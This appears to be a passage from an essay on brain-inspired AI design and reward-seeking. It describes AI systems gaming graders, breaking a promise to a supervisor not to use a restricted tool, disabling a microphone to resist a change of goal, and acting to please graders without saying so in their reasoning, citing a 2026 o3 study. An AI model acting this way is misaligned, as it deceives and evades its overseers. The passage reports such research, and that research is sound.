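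Hawkins's map has no reward for a machine to cheat, but the problem returns as soon as an engineer adds a goal. Hawkins thinks a machine would ignore a new instruction only if someone designed it to. An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that a goal could be enough. If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot can predict that hearing the request will mean no coffee, so turning off its microphone becomes a good plan. Hawkins's safeguards would help against a weak machine, but a more intelligent one could look for ways round them.

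### What the grader wants and what the developer wants

The best measurements of this problem come from models with trained-in goals. A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve claims put in a prompt or recognise a test.

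The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as a difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = p_1 - p_2$$

Here $p_1$ is how often a behaviour appears in the copy that believes the grader rewards it and the developers want the opposite, and $p_2$ is how often it appears in the copy with the reverse beliefs. If the documents only made the behaviour more familiar, both copies should change in the same way and the gap should stay near zero.

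Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
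|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it almost always keep its promise, even though it also learned that the company's leaders preferred completion. The gap also grew in a second honesty test, about falsified reports. Later versions sided more with the grader on harmless matters of programming style too. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, produced little change, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

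To check the method, the team applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. In one of them, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In an especially clear case, a user asked o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 reasoned about the conflict and answered 4.

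These results come from unfinished versions of one model, o3, and the version OpenAI released also had safety training. But more training won't necessarily remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full marks and so isn't corrected. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't catch every case either. In tests designed to expose this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent.

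Nobody has run a comparable test on a machine with a built-in steering subsystem, because no such machine is capable enough. Such a machine might do better, since most people who know that heroin is pleasant don't set out to take it, which suggests that a learner can know what its reward circuits respond to without making that its goal. However, a steering subsystem keeps producing rewards for as long as the machine runs, whereas a language model usually stops being graded after training, so a machine that did decide to pursue its own reward would always have a reward signal to pursue. Byrnes calls the safe design of these reward signals an open problem.

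### The record of language models

Byrnes expects that language models will fall short of general intelligence and that AI researchers will eventually adopt a design closer to the brain's, with a learner that keeps updating its model of the world and a fixed source of reward. LeCun agrees about the limits of language models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun still called them a dead end in July 2026.

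The models' progress that year makes this harder to believe. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that its best model completed 41.3 per cent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system a year earlier. But Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any task, partly because they relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas.

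These systems don't clearly test either side's view, because they are no longer trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning has given them something like the motivation that Byrnes thought Hawkins's machine would lack. Byrnes's stronger prediction is about learning that continues during use, for which current models still depend on notes and databases outside the network. Marblestone concedes that if they can reach general intelligence that way, Byrnes's theory of the brain will have little to offer AI safety.

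### Which human drives to copy

If engineers build a steering subsystem, human social instincts are an obvious model for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the maternal instinct makes him more hopeful about AI, because it lets a baby strongly influence a more intelligent and powerful adult. Marblestone thinks neuroscientists could build a research programme around these instincts by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social habits. He also warns that a method that works in human brains might not work in a far more intelligent machine.

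A faithful copy of the brain's innate drives would include much that nobody wants. The same parts of the brain contribute to jealousy, status-seeking and fear of strangers, and a mother's devotion to her child can make her dangerous to others. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain and hypothalamus produced despair and shame as well as extreme generosity. An animal's drives also change with circumstances such as puberty or a rise in dominance, and a machine that copied this flexibility might not keep the character it had during testing.

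Byrnes would therefore copy only some of the brain's innate drives, giving the machine more sympathy than people have and no jealousy. That requires knowing what each circuit does, and the circuits may not have separate functions. An instinct can persist through evolution if it helps on balance, so a single reaction might have been useful in 500 kinds of situation and harmful in 499 others, with no simple description of its purpose. An engineer who removed jealousy might also weaken loyalty, and might not find out until a situation required loyalty.
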